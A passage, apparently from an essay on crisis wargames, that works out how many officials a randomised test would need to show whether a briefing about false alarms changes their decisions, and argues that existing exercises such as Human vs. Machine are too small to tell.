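The 170 decisions must be independent. Five people who discuss the crisis and agree on an order have made one decision. If one official plays ten incidents, those decisions aren't independent either, because a cautious person will tend to be cautious every time.

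| Design | Officials needed in total |
|---|---|
| Each official decides alone | 340 |
| The same, if 20% drop out before the game | 425 |
| Teams of five, with one decision per team | 1,700 |
| Each official decides alone, plus a separate group of 340 who face a real attack | 680 |

The last design would test whether the briefing had merely made officials distrust every alarm. If briefed officials also held fire while real missiles approached South's ships, the briefing would have kept them from acting on false alarms but led them to ignore real attacks.

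Most exercises are far too small to show whether awareness changes what leaders do. *Human vs. Machine* was unusually large, with 214 experts, but they formed only 48 teams. If the organisers had briefed half of those teams, they would have had about an 18% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of teams making a particular choice. For an 80% chance, the briefing would have had to raise that share to about 87%. Lin-Greenberg's wargame had seven teams, and RAND's 2020 wargame was a single exercise.

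Senior officials have little time, and organisers usually want them to talk to one another because participants find the discussion most valuable. Organisers also tend to give everyone the same briefing and change the scenario between events, so they cannot combine the results. A small exercise can be a good way to find gaps in a plan, but it can't show whether awareness changes decisions. Finding "no significant difference" among 48 teams would not show that the briefing had failed.

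Even a test with 340 officials would leave some doubt, because few would ever be ministers and all would know that the sailors' deaths were fictional. It would still be better evidence than Petrov's interviews or Reagan's diary. Some war colleges teach several hundred officers a year and already give them lectures and crisis games. One of these colleges could run the simplest version of the test by randomly choosing which students hear the lecture before the game and which hear it afterwards.
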